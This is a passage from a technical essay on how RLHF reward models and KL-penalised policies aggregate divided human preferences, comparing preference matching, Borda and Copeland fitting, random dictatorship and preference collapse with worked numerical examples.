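- Put the two large blocs together. All their win rates are 50%, so their matching distribution is one third each. Adding the 10% who favour B gives 30% A, 40% B and 30% C.
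- Put the people who rank A≻B≻C with those who rank B≻A≻C. They all place C last and split 45 to 10 between A and B. Adding the bloc that favours C gives 45% A, 10% B and 45% C.

So B, the compromise response, is either the most likely output or the least likely, depending on an arbitrary choice of grouping.

The proof holds if, in every permitted subgroup, the share of people who rank each response first equals its probability in the subgroup's matching distribution. This is Luce's choice axiom applied to the subgroup. The standard model with this property is the *Plackett–Luce model*, which builds a ranking from the top. It draws the first response with probability proportional to its weight, then draws each later one from the remaining responses in the same way. With weights of 3, 3 and 2 for A, A′ and B, it produces a population with the same win rates as the one in the table. But in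 that population only 25% rank B first, and 30% rank B between A and A′. That 30% seems implausibly high, because A and A′ are two phrasings of the same answer.

Restricting subgroups to those that satisfy Luce's axiom would make the theorem true, and the target would then always equal the first-choice shares. But someone would have to check that each proposed subgroup satisfies the axiom, and the restriction is close to the kind of assumption about how rankings arise that Xiao and colleagues wanted to avoid.

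The three criteria can't all hold in general. In the population with two phrasings, preference matching requires 25% for B because the whole population is BT-embeddable, while the person-by-person version of group preference matching requires 40%. No method can therefore satisfy all three criteria in this population, although Xiao and colleagues hope that future methods will satisfy them all. Preference equivalence only requires A and A′ to be equally likely, so it doesn't cause the conflict. Limiting preference matching to populations that obey Luce's axiom, which include every population with only two responses, would make the other two criteria compatible.

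| Criterion | Population 1 (A/B) | Population 2 (A/B/C) | Population 3 (A/B/C) | Two phrasings (A/A′/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference matching | 60/40 | no requirement | no requirement | 37.5/37.5/25 |
| Preference equivalence | no requirement | one third each | no requirement | A and A′ equal |
| Group preference matching, any valid division | 60/40 | one third each | 45/10/45 or 30/40/30, among others | B 25%, 40% or anything between |
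| Group preference matching, person by person | 60/40 | one third each | 45/10/45 | 30/30/40 |

### Near-duplicate responses

The situation in the two-phrasing example happens all the time in language models. In Population 1, 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, so preference matching gives B 40%. Adding paraphrases of A lowers B's share even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed. If the same 60% prefer each phrasing of A to B, B gets 25% with two phrasings, 6% with ten, and 0.7% with a hundred.

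Voting theorists call such near-duplicate candidates *clones*. Halpern and colleagues explain that clones are so common here because developers sample candidate responses from a model that concentrates on a few kinds of answer. One substantive answer therefore appears in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions reflects the sampling and filtering as much as anyone's preferences. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find.

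The survey defines robustness to clones as a condition on rewards: adding a near-copy of a response should give the two nearly equal scores and barely change the scores of other responses. Standard BT reward learning fails this condition because it ranks responses by their Borda scores, which depend on which other responses are present. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Responses in crowded regions then count for less when developers fit the scores. The resulting scores are provably robust to clones if win rates vary smoothly across the space, but someone still has to choose the distance measure, and so decide when two answers count as the same.

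Robust scores would not preserve B's probability in the example, though. The gap between the scores of A and B is 0.41 both before and after the paraphrase is added, so the scores are already robust. B loses probability because the softmax formula gives every response its own share, and A and its paraphrase A′ now each get one. Undoing this would require applying the weights to the policy as well. If A and A′ each count for half, their combined weight is 1.5 against B's 1, and B returns to 40%. This calculation covers one easy case and is not an established method.

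First-choice shares don't have this problem as long as each person ranks the phrasings of an answer next to one another. The 60% who favour A's answer split among its versions, and B keeps its 40% no matter how many versions there are. Maximal lotteries, the voting rule closest to Nash learning, also ignore exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate copies can change the result, however close they are.

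For a language model, this seems to me a stronger consideration than any of the technical difficulties with the uniqueness proof.

 The cost of matching win rates exactly is that the number of available phrasings helps to decide how often a minority's answer appears.

### Letting a random person decide

Applied to individuals, group preference matching picks a person at random and gives their favourite response. Voting theorists call this rule *random dictatorship*. *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the rule that gives each response a probability equal to its share of first choices. Xiao and colleagues recommend these shares as an approximation to their target, and under their limiting argument the approximation becomes exact.

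The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, the rule is the only lottery that treats all voters alike, never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other, and never rewards anyone for misreporting their ranking. Kim and colleagues add that a bloc of voters cannot gain a probability above its share of the population by misreporting. Gibbard thought the rule left too much to chance for an election, but that objection is weaker for a model, which makes a new draw for each request.

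Random dictatorship also respects pairwise preferences, but in a different sense from preference matching. Sprumont (2025) points out in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* that random dictatorship picks A with probability P(A≻B) when only A and B are available. When C is added, it takes probability from whichever response its supporters would otherwise have chosen, so the ratio between the probabilities of A and B can change. Preference matching requires that ratio to stay the same.

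The difference matters to a developer who removes unacceptable responses. If B is unacceptable in Population 3, the 10% of people who favoured it would choose A next, so the policy becomes 55% A and 45% C. A softmax would instead divide B's probability between A and C in proportion to their existing probabilities. A developer who follows first choices must therefore also know what people would choose next.

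The rule's main weakness is that it ignores everything below first place. If 100 people each have a different favourite that the other 99 rank near the bottom, and all of them rank one shared response second, random dictatorship never produces the shared response. Each person gets their own favourite 1% of the time and something they dislike the other 99%. Everyone would probably rather have the shared response every time. This could easily happen with long answers, where few people would choose exactly the same text. Grouping responses by substance before counting favourites would help, but it brings back the question of which answers count as the same.

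### What win rates leave open

Even a developer who accepts first-choice shares as the target may be unable to compute them. Consider two populations:

- Half rank A≻B≻C and half rank C≻B≻A.
- Half rank B≻A≻C and half rank C≻A≻B.

Every win rate in both populations is 50%, but the first-choice shares are 50% A and 50% C in one and 50% B and 50% C in the other. A method that uses only win rates must return the same policy for both, so it fails to match the first-choice shares of at least one. More comparisons wouldn't help, because even the exact win rates are identical.

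Sprumont gives the same example with different labels, and Kim and colleagues conclude from it that no preference learning algorithm that maps win rates to a policy can implement random dictatorship. Most alignment methods use only win rates, so they cannot implement it.

The error can be large. Suppose there are M responses and all win rates are 50%. Any policy gives at least one response a probability of 1/M or less. But half the population might rank that response first while the other half holds the reverse ranking, since this also makes every win rate 50%. The response's probability is then at most 2/M of its first-choice share, or 2% with 100 responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a larger fraction in every population.

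With three responses, it is easy to see what the win rates do reveal. A person who ranks B first contributes two pairwise wins to it, a person who ranks it second contributes one, and a person who ranks it last contributes none. Adding B's two win rates therefore gives

P(B≻A) + P(B≻C) = 1 + (share ranking B first) − (share ranking B last).

The win rates determine the difference between the two shares, but not the shares themselves. In Population 3 the difference is 10 percentage points, because 10% rank B first and nobody ranks it last. A population in which 55% rank B≻A≻C and 45% rank C≻A≻B has the same win rates, even though everyone in it ranks B either first or last. The first-choice target for B is 10% in Population 3 and 55% in this second population.

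Sprumont shows that this ambiguity is the normal case. With three responses, the win rates determine the first-choice shares only when people are unanimous about at least one pair, or when the sum P(A≻B) + P(B≻C) + P(C≻A) equals 1 or 2, the lowest and highest values that consistent rankings allow. In Population 2 the sum is 2, so the win rates determine the target, but in Population 3 the sum is 1.45 and no pair is unanimous, so they don't determine it.

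A method can still return the first-choice shares of *some* population that fits the win rates. Sprumont proves that some such methods also treat all responses alike, but there is more than one, and the data do not determine which to use.

Extra knowledge about the population can remove the ambiguity. If a developer knows that nobody ranks B last in Population 3, the formula gives B a first-choice share of 10%. In the population with two phrasings, the developer needs to know only that nobody would rank B between A and A′. Everyone who prefers B to A must then rank B first, so B's share is its win rate of 40%. Sprumont identifies a more general restriction that works for any number of responses. Every ranking must be one that can be built from the bottom up by a series of choices between two responses, with certain links between successive choices.

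Developers could also ask people for the best of three responses instead of the better of two. Halpern and colleagues cite a result that, under suitable conditions, this reveals the distribution of preferences almost completely. When labelers rank four to nine responses, their rankings already include first choices among those candidates, but developers lose this information when they pool the rankings into win rates. Keeping the first choices would not be enough if only one person ranks the responses to each prompt, because that person's favourite then has a recorded first-choice share of 100%. To estimate a population's shares, developers need rankings from several people on the same prompt, or some way to pool similar prompts.

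## Fitting one reward model to a divided population

The first step of RLHF fits a score to each response. Applying softmax to these scores gives a distribution, which we can check against the three criteria. The second step of training changes the proportions, so deployed models don't sample from this distribution. However, the scores are that step's only information about people's preferences.

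### Why the scores follow the Borda order

Suppose developers compare all pairs equally often and collect enough labels for the recorded win rates to equal the population's. Write P_ij for P(i≻j). Fitting the reward model then means minimising

L(r) = −Σ P_ij log σ(r_i − r_j),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so setting the derivative of L with respect to r_k to zero gives

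Σ σ(r_k − r_j) = Σ P_kj,

with both sums over the rivals j of response k. The right-hand side is the Borda score of k, the sum of its actual win rates. The left-hand side is the sum of the win rates that the fitted scores imply. So the fit reproduces each response's total, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular rival.

Adding σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides of this equation turns the left-hand side into F(r_k), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r_j) over all responses, including k. F is the same function for every response and is strictly increasing in t, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

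*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this result for pairs drawn uniformly at random, unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. The proof adds a small penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, because the loss may otherwise have no minimum. For example, if everyone prefers A to B, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss. The penalty adds a term proportional to r_k to the left-hand side. That side still increases with the score, so the Borda order doesn't change.

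Siththaranjan and colleagues study *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model, such as who made the judgment. They imagine a college admissions assistant whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, the fitted score for mentioning it is ln 4, or about 1.39, lower than the score for leaving it out. A policy that sampled from the softmax of these scores would still mention the grant 20% of the time, but one that always chose the highest score would never mention it.

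A response that everyone finds middling can also get the same score as one that half the population loves and half hates. To capture this difference, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of possible scores for each response. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. The method detected the conflict between the two aims, and penalising responses with widely spread scores made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A wide spread indicates that people disagree about a response, but it doesn't determine how often a policy should give it.

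Borda scores also give labelers a reason to misreport their preferences. In the earlier colour example, red beat blue by 7 points to 6. The three people who put blue first and red second can make blue win by ranking red last. Red then falls to 4 points, green rises to 5 and blue stays at 6.

### The fitted distribution in the test populations

A fitted reward model followed by a softmax satisfies preference matching and preference equivalence, but Xiao and colleagues conclude that it fails group preference matching.

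Preference matching holds because each pair's term in the loss is smallest when the fitted win rate equals the actual one. In a BT-embeddable population, some set of scores achieves this for all pairs at once, so those scores minimise the whole loss and their softmax is the matching distribution. For Population 1, that distribution is 60% A and 40% B. The penalty on large scores changes the result slightly, giving A 59.8% when λ = 0.01.

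Preference equivalence holds because interchangeable responses have the same Borda score and therefore the same fitted score. For Population 2, the fitted distribution gives A, B and C one third each. But equivalence depends on comparing all pairs equally often, which is unlikely in practice because sampling favours some kinds of answer. If developers compare A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs, the fitted distribution becomes 38% A, 29% B and 33% C, although nobody's preferences have changed. Preference matching is more robust, because a fit that reproduces every win rate exactly is best no matter how often each pair appears.

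In Population 3, the Borda scores are 1.1 for B, 1.0 for A and 0.9 for C. A's score of exactly 1 puts it halfway between the other two, so the fit has only one unknown, the gap d between neighbours, which solves σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.1. The solution is d ≈ 0.134, and the softmax gives

A 33.1%, B 37.9%, C 29.0%.

The first-choice shares of responses A, B and C are 45%, 10% and 45%. The fitted reward model gives B, the compromise, nearly four times its first-choice share, and gives A and C, the favourites of the two large blocs, less than theirs. It also gets the win rates wrong, because B beats both A and C by 55 to 45, while the fitted scores imply 53 to 47 against A and 57 to 43 against C.

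Xiao and colleagues state without proof that the fit misses the group preference matching target in some populations. Population 3 is one of them, even though its target depends on how the population is divided. C is the first choice of 45% of the population. Its share of the target can fall below 45% only when its supporters share a subgroup with people who rank A≻B≻C, and a short calculation shows that each such person reduces C's share by at most a third of one person's weight. Since 45% of the population ranks A≻B≻C, C's share of the target is at least 30% under every valid division, but the fit gives it 29%.

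That error is small, but it can be much larger if the goal is to match first choices. The earlier population of 55% B≻A≻C and 45% C≻A≻B has the same win rates as Population 3, so it gets the same fitted distribution. That distribution gives A 33%, although nobody ranks A first, and B 38%, although 55% rank B first.

### One label per pair

The Borda rule can miss a Condorcet winner, so the Borda result seems to count against RLHF by the standards of voting theory. Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF nevertheless works well in practice because developers usually collect only one label per pair. They prove that if each pair has exactly one label, the fitted scores satisfy Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

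With one label per pair, the Borda result implies that a response that wins all its comparisons must come first. Every recorded win rate is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score, the sum of its win rates, equals its Copeland score, the number of its wins. Pareto optimality can still fail. If the labels are A≻B, B≻C and C≻A, all three responses get equal scores, even though every recorded comparison of A with B favours A. Majority consistency has no clear meaning here, since labelers need not have a consistent favourite.

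However, the theorem concerns the winner in the labels, which can differ from the winner in the population. Suppose a different randomly chosen person from Population 3 labels each pair. B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. A wins both of its comparisons 25% of the time and C 20%, and in the remaining 25% of cases the labels form a cycle. The fit therefore ranks B, the population's Condorcet winner, alone in first place less than a third of the time.

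If one person labels all three pairs and answers consistently, the winner is that person's favourite, so B wins only 10% of the time, and A and C each win 45% of the time. Collecting labels this way amounts to letting a random person decide the response to that prompt.

When different people label the pairs, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of responses grows. If opinion is evenly split on every pair among nine responses, the probability that one of them wins all eight of its comparisons is 9/256, or 3.5%, so the theorem's guarantee about Condorcet winners rarely applies.

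Collecting only one label per pair also discards the proportion of people who prefer each response. In Population 1, the single label is either A≻B or B≻A. Without a penalty on large scores, the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens in favor of the preferred response, so the softmax probability of that response approaches 100%. The preference matching result still holds, because it concerns the population's true win rates.

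A real reward model is one network trained on many prompts, so labels from different people on similar prompts affect the same parameters. To the extent that the network averages over these labels, its scores should move back towards the population's win rates, which brings back the proportions in Population 1 but also the Borda order. The one-label theorem therefore seems a weak explanation of RLHF's success. It applies best to a network that treats all prompts as unrelated, and such a network would be of little use on new prompts.

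### Fitting majority verdicts

When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose counting only the majority's verdict. The loss becomes

−Σ 1[P_ij > 1/2] log σ(r_i − r_j),

where the bracket equals 1 if a majority prefers i to j and 0 otherwise. They call this *Copeland RLHF*, because the argument that gave the Borda order now gives the Copeland order. If every person ranks all the responses, the method satisfies all four voting axioms. For Pareto optimality, suppose everyone prefers A to B. Anyone who prefers B to a third response then also prefers A to it, so A beats everything that B beats, and beats B as well. Its Copeland score must be higher.

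The drawback is that this discards the size of the majority. In Population 1, the 60% win rate becomes 100%, and the loss is −log σ(r_A − r_B), which has no minimum because widening the gap between the scores always lowers it. A's probability therefore approaches 100%. A penalty on large scores keeps the gap finite, but the penalty then determines its size. At λ = 0.01, A gets 98% whether its majority is 51% or 99%. If developers instead stop training early, the gap depends on how long they trained, so preference matching fails either way.

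In larger populations with no tied pairs, every response in the Smith set likewise beats every response outside it, so the loss does not limit the gap in scores between the two groups. Without a penalty, the softmax then puts all its probability on the Smith set. In Population 3, B gets 100%. In Population 2, the cycle keeps the scores equal, so each response gets one third. Copeland RLHF therefore meets the strong Smith condition, which no method can combine with preference matching.

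Xiao and colleagues present the method as a more principled choice for developers who collect several labels per pair. It is more principled if the aim is to find the response that a majority prefers. But a developer who wants proportional output needs the extra labels to learn the size of the majority, and the method discards that information.

### Reward models that cannot fit every score

All the results so far assume that the reward model can give any score to any response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the case where it can't. In their *linear social choice* model, each response has a fixed list of numerical features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Training sets only the weights, much like training the last layer of a network with the rest frozen.

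Requiring a reward to be linear in its features can rule out most rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses and a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward must either increase or decrease with the feature, so it can produce only two of the six possible strict rankings.

Preference matching can fail for the same reason. Suppose the middle response beats each of the others by 2 to 1, and the other two are evenly matched. The population is BT-embeddable, with a matching distribution of 25%, 50% and 25%. But the best linear reward gives all three responses the same score, and so a softmax probability of one third each, because any slope that improves the fit for one neighbour of the middle response worsens it equally for the other.

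Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted with the BT loss can violate both pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality. The second failure is more surprising because the fitted reward can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the other. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes Ge and colleagues' counterexample, which has two features and two groups of people. The larger group wants the sum of the features to be high, and the smaller group wants the first feature to be low.

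1. Place three responses at a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). The larger group ranks them a≻b≻c and the smaller group ranks them in reverse, so all three win rates are equal. As in Population 3, the fit puts the middle response exactly halfway between the others.
2. Going from b to a adds 1 to the first feature and nothing to the second. Going from c to b adds 1 to both. The two steps can raise the score equally only if the second feature has no weight, so the fitted reward depends on the first feature alone.
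3. Add a near-copy of each response, and place the copy of c at (−δ, 2δ) for a tiny δ. Its features have a higher sum than those of c, and its first feature is lower, so both groups prefer the copy. The fitted reward hardly changes, and it ranks the copy below c.

The two groups disagree about how to rank a, b and c, which lie far apart, and those disagreements determine the weights. The comparison on which everyone agrees is between two responses so close together that it barely affects the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy describe this as a limited budget for the size of the weights, which goes mostly to frequent comparisons and comparisons between distant responses.

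Ge and colleagues' result covers many other convex losses, so replacing the BT formula wouldn't help. (Nasipuri and colleagues report a wrong value in its published proof but say that it can be corrected.) According to Nasipuri and colleagues, no rule that uses only the majority's verdict on each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality if the output must be a linear reward. Copeland RLHF's Pareto guarantee therefore depends on its unrestricted scores.

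Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the response with the highest Copeland score that a linear reward can place there without violating a unanimous preference. In a summary of the paper, co-author Micha (2025) notes that the rule also satisfies majority consistency and pairwise majority consistency. Like Copeland RLHF, it is designed to rank responses correctly and sets no target for their proportions.

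Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether more flexible reward models would solve the problem. They treat written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, which makes unanimity more likely than it would be among thousands of people. They prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and suitably bounded weights. Their construction for polynomials of degree n uses n(n + 1) + 2 responses, so eight responses are enough to make a quadratic reward fail, and 112 are enough for one of degree 10. The failure appears when there are more responses than the model can score independently. Language models certainly have that many possible responses, but the proofs rely on deliberately placed responses and don't show how often ordinary data cause the problem.

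Hollender and Kraiczy also consider a remedy that changes which responses are compared. If the directions between compared responses are spread uniformly through the feature space, and all the distances are equal, linear rewards recover Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, but pairwise majority consistency can still fail. This is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's ICLR 2026 abstract, that uniform coverage exactly restores the axiomatic guarantees for broad classes of losses. Real comparisons are unlikely to meet these conditions, but developers could get closer by selecting or reweighting pairs.

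Nasipuri and colleagues instead take the data as given and measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying the axioms. They allow a separate correction to each response's score and compute the smallest total correction that would satisfy the axioms. The corrections can't help with new responses, so a second version of their method also penalises mistakes by the linear part alone. On a data set of human judgments about deliberation, this linear reward violated the axioms 16% less often than one fitted with the ordinary BT loss. The experiment counted ranking errors but did not measure whether the proportions were right.

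### Aiming at first choices

Xiao and colleagues suggest another change to the loss for developers who want group preference matching. Given a target distribution p*, they replace each actual win rate with the one that the target implies:

−Σ p*_i / (p*_i + p*_j) · log σ(r_i − r_j).

These artificial win rates are BT-embeddable by construction, so the fit reproduces them and the softmax returns p*. The method reaches this target by replacing the comparisons that people made. In Population 3, with first-choice shares as the target, the loss uses a win rate of 45/55, or 82%, for A over B, although 55% of people prefer B to A.

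Developers must know p* before they can write down the loss, and if they already know it for a prompt, they don't need a reward model to find it. The fit could be useful only for generalizing to prompts where p* is unknown. Xiao and colleagues would estimate p* from first-choice shares, and they acknowledge that their modified losses need far more labelers and data than usual. With few labelers, many responses will be no labeler's first choice. The weight for any two such responses is 0/0, so developers would have to smooth the estimates or drop the pair.

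A simpler way to use the same information is to ask each person for the best response and train the policy to predict the answer. If a fraction f_i of people pick response i, the average loss is the *cross-entropy*

−Σ f_i log π(i).

This equals a constant plus the KL divergence of π from f, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The optimum is therefore the first-choice shares, and finding it doesn't require a reward model, a softmax of fitted scores or dividing the population into subgroups. Responses that nobody picks are not a problem because they drop out of the sum.

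| What developers fit | Population 1 (A/B) | Population 2 (A/B/C) | Population 3 (A/B/C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, to win rates | 60/40 | one third each | 33/38/29 |
| Scores, to majority verdicts | 100/0 | one third each | 0/100/0 |
| Scores, to win rates implied by first-choice shares | 60/40 | one third each | 45/10/45 |
| Policy, to first choices | 60/40 | one third each | 45/10/45 |

The last two rows give the same results but need different data. The reweighted loss requires an estimate of the shares for each prompt, which takes data from several people per prompt. Cross-entropy can use a single pick per prompt, because each pick is a random draw from the population's first choices. If a network is trained on many similar prompts with picks from different people, its best prediction is the distribution of those picks, so it can learn the shares without anyone calculating them, provided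 it generalises across the prompts instead of memorising each answer.

But people can only pick from the responses they see. Suppose the model that generates candidates produces A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and each person in Population 1 picks from two independent samples. Both samples are A in 81% of cases, so the person has to pick A. Overall, people pick A 92% of the time, and a policy trained on these picks gives B only 8% of the time. To recover the 60-40 split, developers would have to show both responses to everyone. For open-ended prompts, they would first have to find the substantively different answers, and sampling from the model is most likely to miss the answer a minority prefers.

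## Training the policy with a penalty for leaving the reference model

In the second step of RLHF, developers train the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, subject to the KL penalty. This objective has an exact solution, so we can compare the distribution that maximizes it with the one that matches people's preferences.

### The distribution that training aims for

For one prompt, the objective is to maximise

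Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Since r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z, substituting for r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. For any two responses, Z cancels:

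π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

If the scores reproduce the win rates, exp(r_A − r_B) equals the odds that people prefer A to B. The policy's odds of producing A rather than B are then people's odds raised to the power 1/β, times the reference model's odds.

In Population 1, people prefer A at odds of 1.5. Suppose the reference model gives A 80% of the time, or at odds of 4. With β = 1, the policy's odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6, so it gives A about 86% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 4 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 231, so it gives A 99.6% of the time.

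The policy matches preferences only if π* is proportional to exp(r), which requires

π_ref ∝ exp(r(1 − 1/β)).

With β = 1, the exponent is zero and the reference has to be uniform. With β below 1, the exponent is negative, so the reference has to give more probability to the responses people like less. The table shows how often the trained policy gives A in Population 1, where the target is 60%.

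| Reference model (A/B) | Policy gives A, β = 1 | Policy gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 85.7% | 99.6% |
| 60/40 | 69.2% | 98.9% |
| 50/50 | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 20/80 | 27.3% | 93.5% |
| 2.5/97.5 | 3.8% | 60.0% |

Training moves even a reference model that already matches the population away from that match. Tuning β does not help much. With the 20-80 reference, β = 0.23 happens to give 60-40, but with the 80-20 reference no value does, because the model already gives A too often and training can only raise A further. The right β would differ from prompt to prompt, and developers normally set one value for all of them.

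Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, an 80-20 preference becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001% at β = 0.1 with an even reference. Even when people prefer one of two synonyms only 52% of the time, the policy uses it 69% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.97% of the time at β = 0.01. These figures assume that the scores are on the BT scale. If developers rescale the scores before training, the same β has a different effect.

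### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It rests on the same formula, solved for the score:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Only gaps between scores matter in the BT loss, so Z drops out, and developers can train the policy on the comparisons directly by minimising the average of

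−log σ(β log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))).

In Population 1, this loss is lowest when β times the change in the log-odds of A equals ln 1.5. With the 80-20 reference and β = 0.1, A again gets a probability of 99.6%. Slocum and colleagues therefore state one result for both methods.

The equivalence holds for the ideal optimum, when the win rates are known and the policy can represent any distribution. When each pair has only one label, the DPO loss, like the reward model's loss, has no minimum at any β, so the outcome depends on when developers stop training.

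### Whether RLHF matches preferences

Published findings appear to conflict on whether RLHF achieves preference matching. Xiao, Li and colleagues concluded in 2024 that standard RLHF does not produce a preference-matching policy, but Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that RLHF satisfies preference matching.

A footnote in the 2025 paper explains the difference: "RLHF" there refers mainly to the reward-modelling step, while the 2024 result is about the policy after training. Both claims are correct, though the 2024 result has an exception, since a uniform reference with β = 1 does give a match. Xiao, Li and colleagues acknowledge this exception but call it practically impossible for a language model. A model that gave every string of tokens the same probability would produce almost only gibberish.

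The other properties of the reward model don't carry over to the policy either. In Population 2 all three scores are equal, so the optimum is the reference model itself at every β. The three interchangeable responses therefore keep any unequal probabilities they had in the reference model, which violates preference equivalence. The policy can also reverse the reward model's ranking. In Population 1 the reward model ranks A above B, but with the 20-80 reference and β = 1, the policy gives B 73% of the time.

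In Population 3, the reward model's fitted distribution is 33% A, 38% B and 29% C. Training the policy with a uniform reference and β = 0.1 changes this to 20% A, 75% B and 5% C. The lowest possible target for C under group preference matching is 30%, so the reward model falls short by one percentage point and the policy by 25.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues call it *preference collapse* when a trained policy virtually disregards minority preferences. Their formal account takes two responses at a time. Let p_ref be the probability that the reference model gives A, given that it gives one of the two, and let p_reward be the softmax probability of A after dividing the scores by β. The trained policy then gives A with probability

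p_ref · p_reward / (p_ref · p_reward + (1 − p_ref)(1 − p_reward)).

If p_ref is 0 or 1, the trained policy's probability is the same, no matter what people prefer. Values close to 0 or 1 have nearly the same effect. With p_ref = 99% and β = 1, the policy gives A 98.5% of the time even if 60% of people prefer B.

To see whether such lopsided references occur, they sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models. The values of p_ref clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward models' preferences on the same pairs were spread much more evenly. They suspect that length is responsible. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has probability one half, 20 extra tokens make a response about a million times less likely.

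However, this measurement applies to exact strings. One long answer can be a million times less likely than one short answer, even if all the long answers that make the same point are together as likely as the short ones. The lopsided pairs therefore don't show how rarely a model expresses a minority's view. Measuring that would require grouping the responses by substance.

A small β also leads to collapse, even when the reference model is not lopsided. Xiao, Li and colleagues note that at β = 0.1, a preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%. By the formula, 62% is enough if the reference is even. A small β also weakens the reference model's influence. If p_ref is 1% and 70% of people prefer A, the policy gives A 2% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. So a large β preserves the reference model's proportions, while a small β exaggerates the majority, and the policy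 matches the population's proportions only by coincidence.

The 2024 paper's appendix defends small β on the grounds that real reward models are imperfect, and dividing their scores by β might bring them closer to people's true preferences, in which case a small β does little harm. This could be right if the reward model's score gaps are too narrow. For β = 0.1 to be harmless in Population 1, the reward model would have to predict a 51-49 split when the true split is 60-40. But the appendix also says that reward models typically overfit their comparisons, and overfitting usually makes the gaps too wide. Correcting that would take a β above 1.

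### Other penalties and early stopping

The KL divergence belongs to a family called *f-divergences*, which measure the distance between two distributions by averaging some convex function f of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference model. One might hope that another member of the family would treat minorities better. For a smooth f and responses that keep some probability, the optimum has the form

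π(y) = π_ref(y) · g((r(y) − λ)/β),

where g is the inverse of the derivative of f and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reference model still multiplies everything, so its bias stays. Xiao, Li and colleagues add that the other divergences are worse in one respect: they miss the target even with β = 1 and a uniform reference, because only the KL divergence makes g exponential.

The size of the error does depend on the divergence. The *forward* KL divergence swaps the two distributions, so it averages over the reference model instead of the policy. In Population 1, with the 80-20 reference and β = 0.1, training with it gives A a probability of 96% instead of 99.6%. B appears about nine times as often, but still far less than 40% of the time.

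Xiao, Li and colleagues accept that early stopping, which means ending training before the policy reaches the optimum, can reduce the bias. They argue that it cannot remove the bias, because training still moves the policy toward a biased optimum. In Population 1, a policy that starts at 80-20 moves away from 60-40 from the first step, so stopping sooner only keeps it from moving further away. A policy that starts at 20-80 with β = 0.1 passes through 60-40 on its way to 93.5%, but developers would have to stop at that moment, and other prompts would reach their targets at other times.

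### What the penalty does to diversity

The penalty has two parts. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes out,

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y),

where H(π) is the *entropy*, −Σ π(y) log π(y), a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The first part rewards variety, and the second charges the policy for responses that the reference model finds unlikely. Standard RLHF gives both the same weight, β.

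Researchers disagree about which part of the objective reduces variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term and says that the penalty only opposes the collapse. The second explanation seems more accurate, because without any penalty the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response. The penalty counteracts this too weakly, since it gives entropy a weight of 0.1 or less and preference matching needs a weight of 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues propose using a weight of 1 and dropping the reference term.

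*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that the optimal policy gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference model does. A probability of one in a million would satisfy the theorem.

Slocum and colleagues tested the role of the entropy term by giving it its own weight, α. With two responses, the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p(y)^(1/α),

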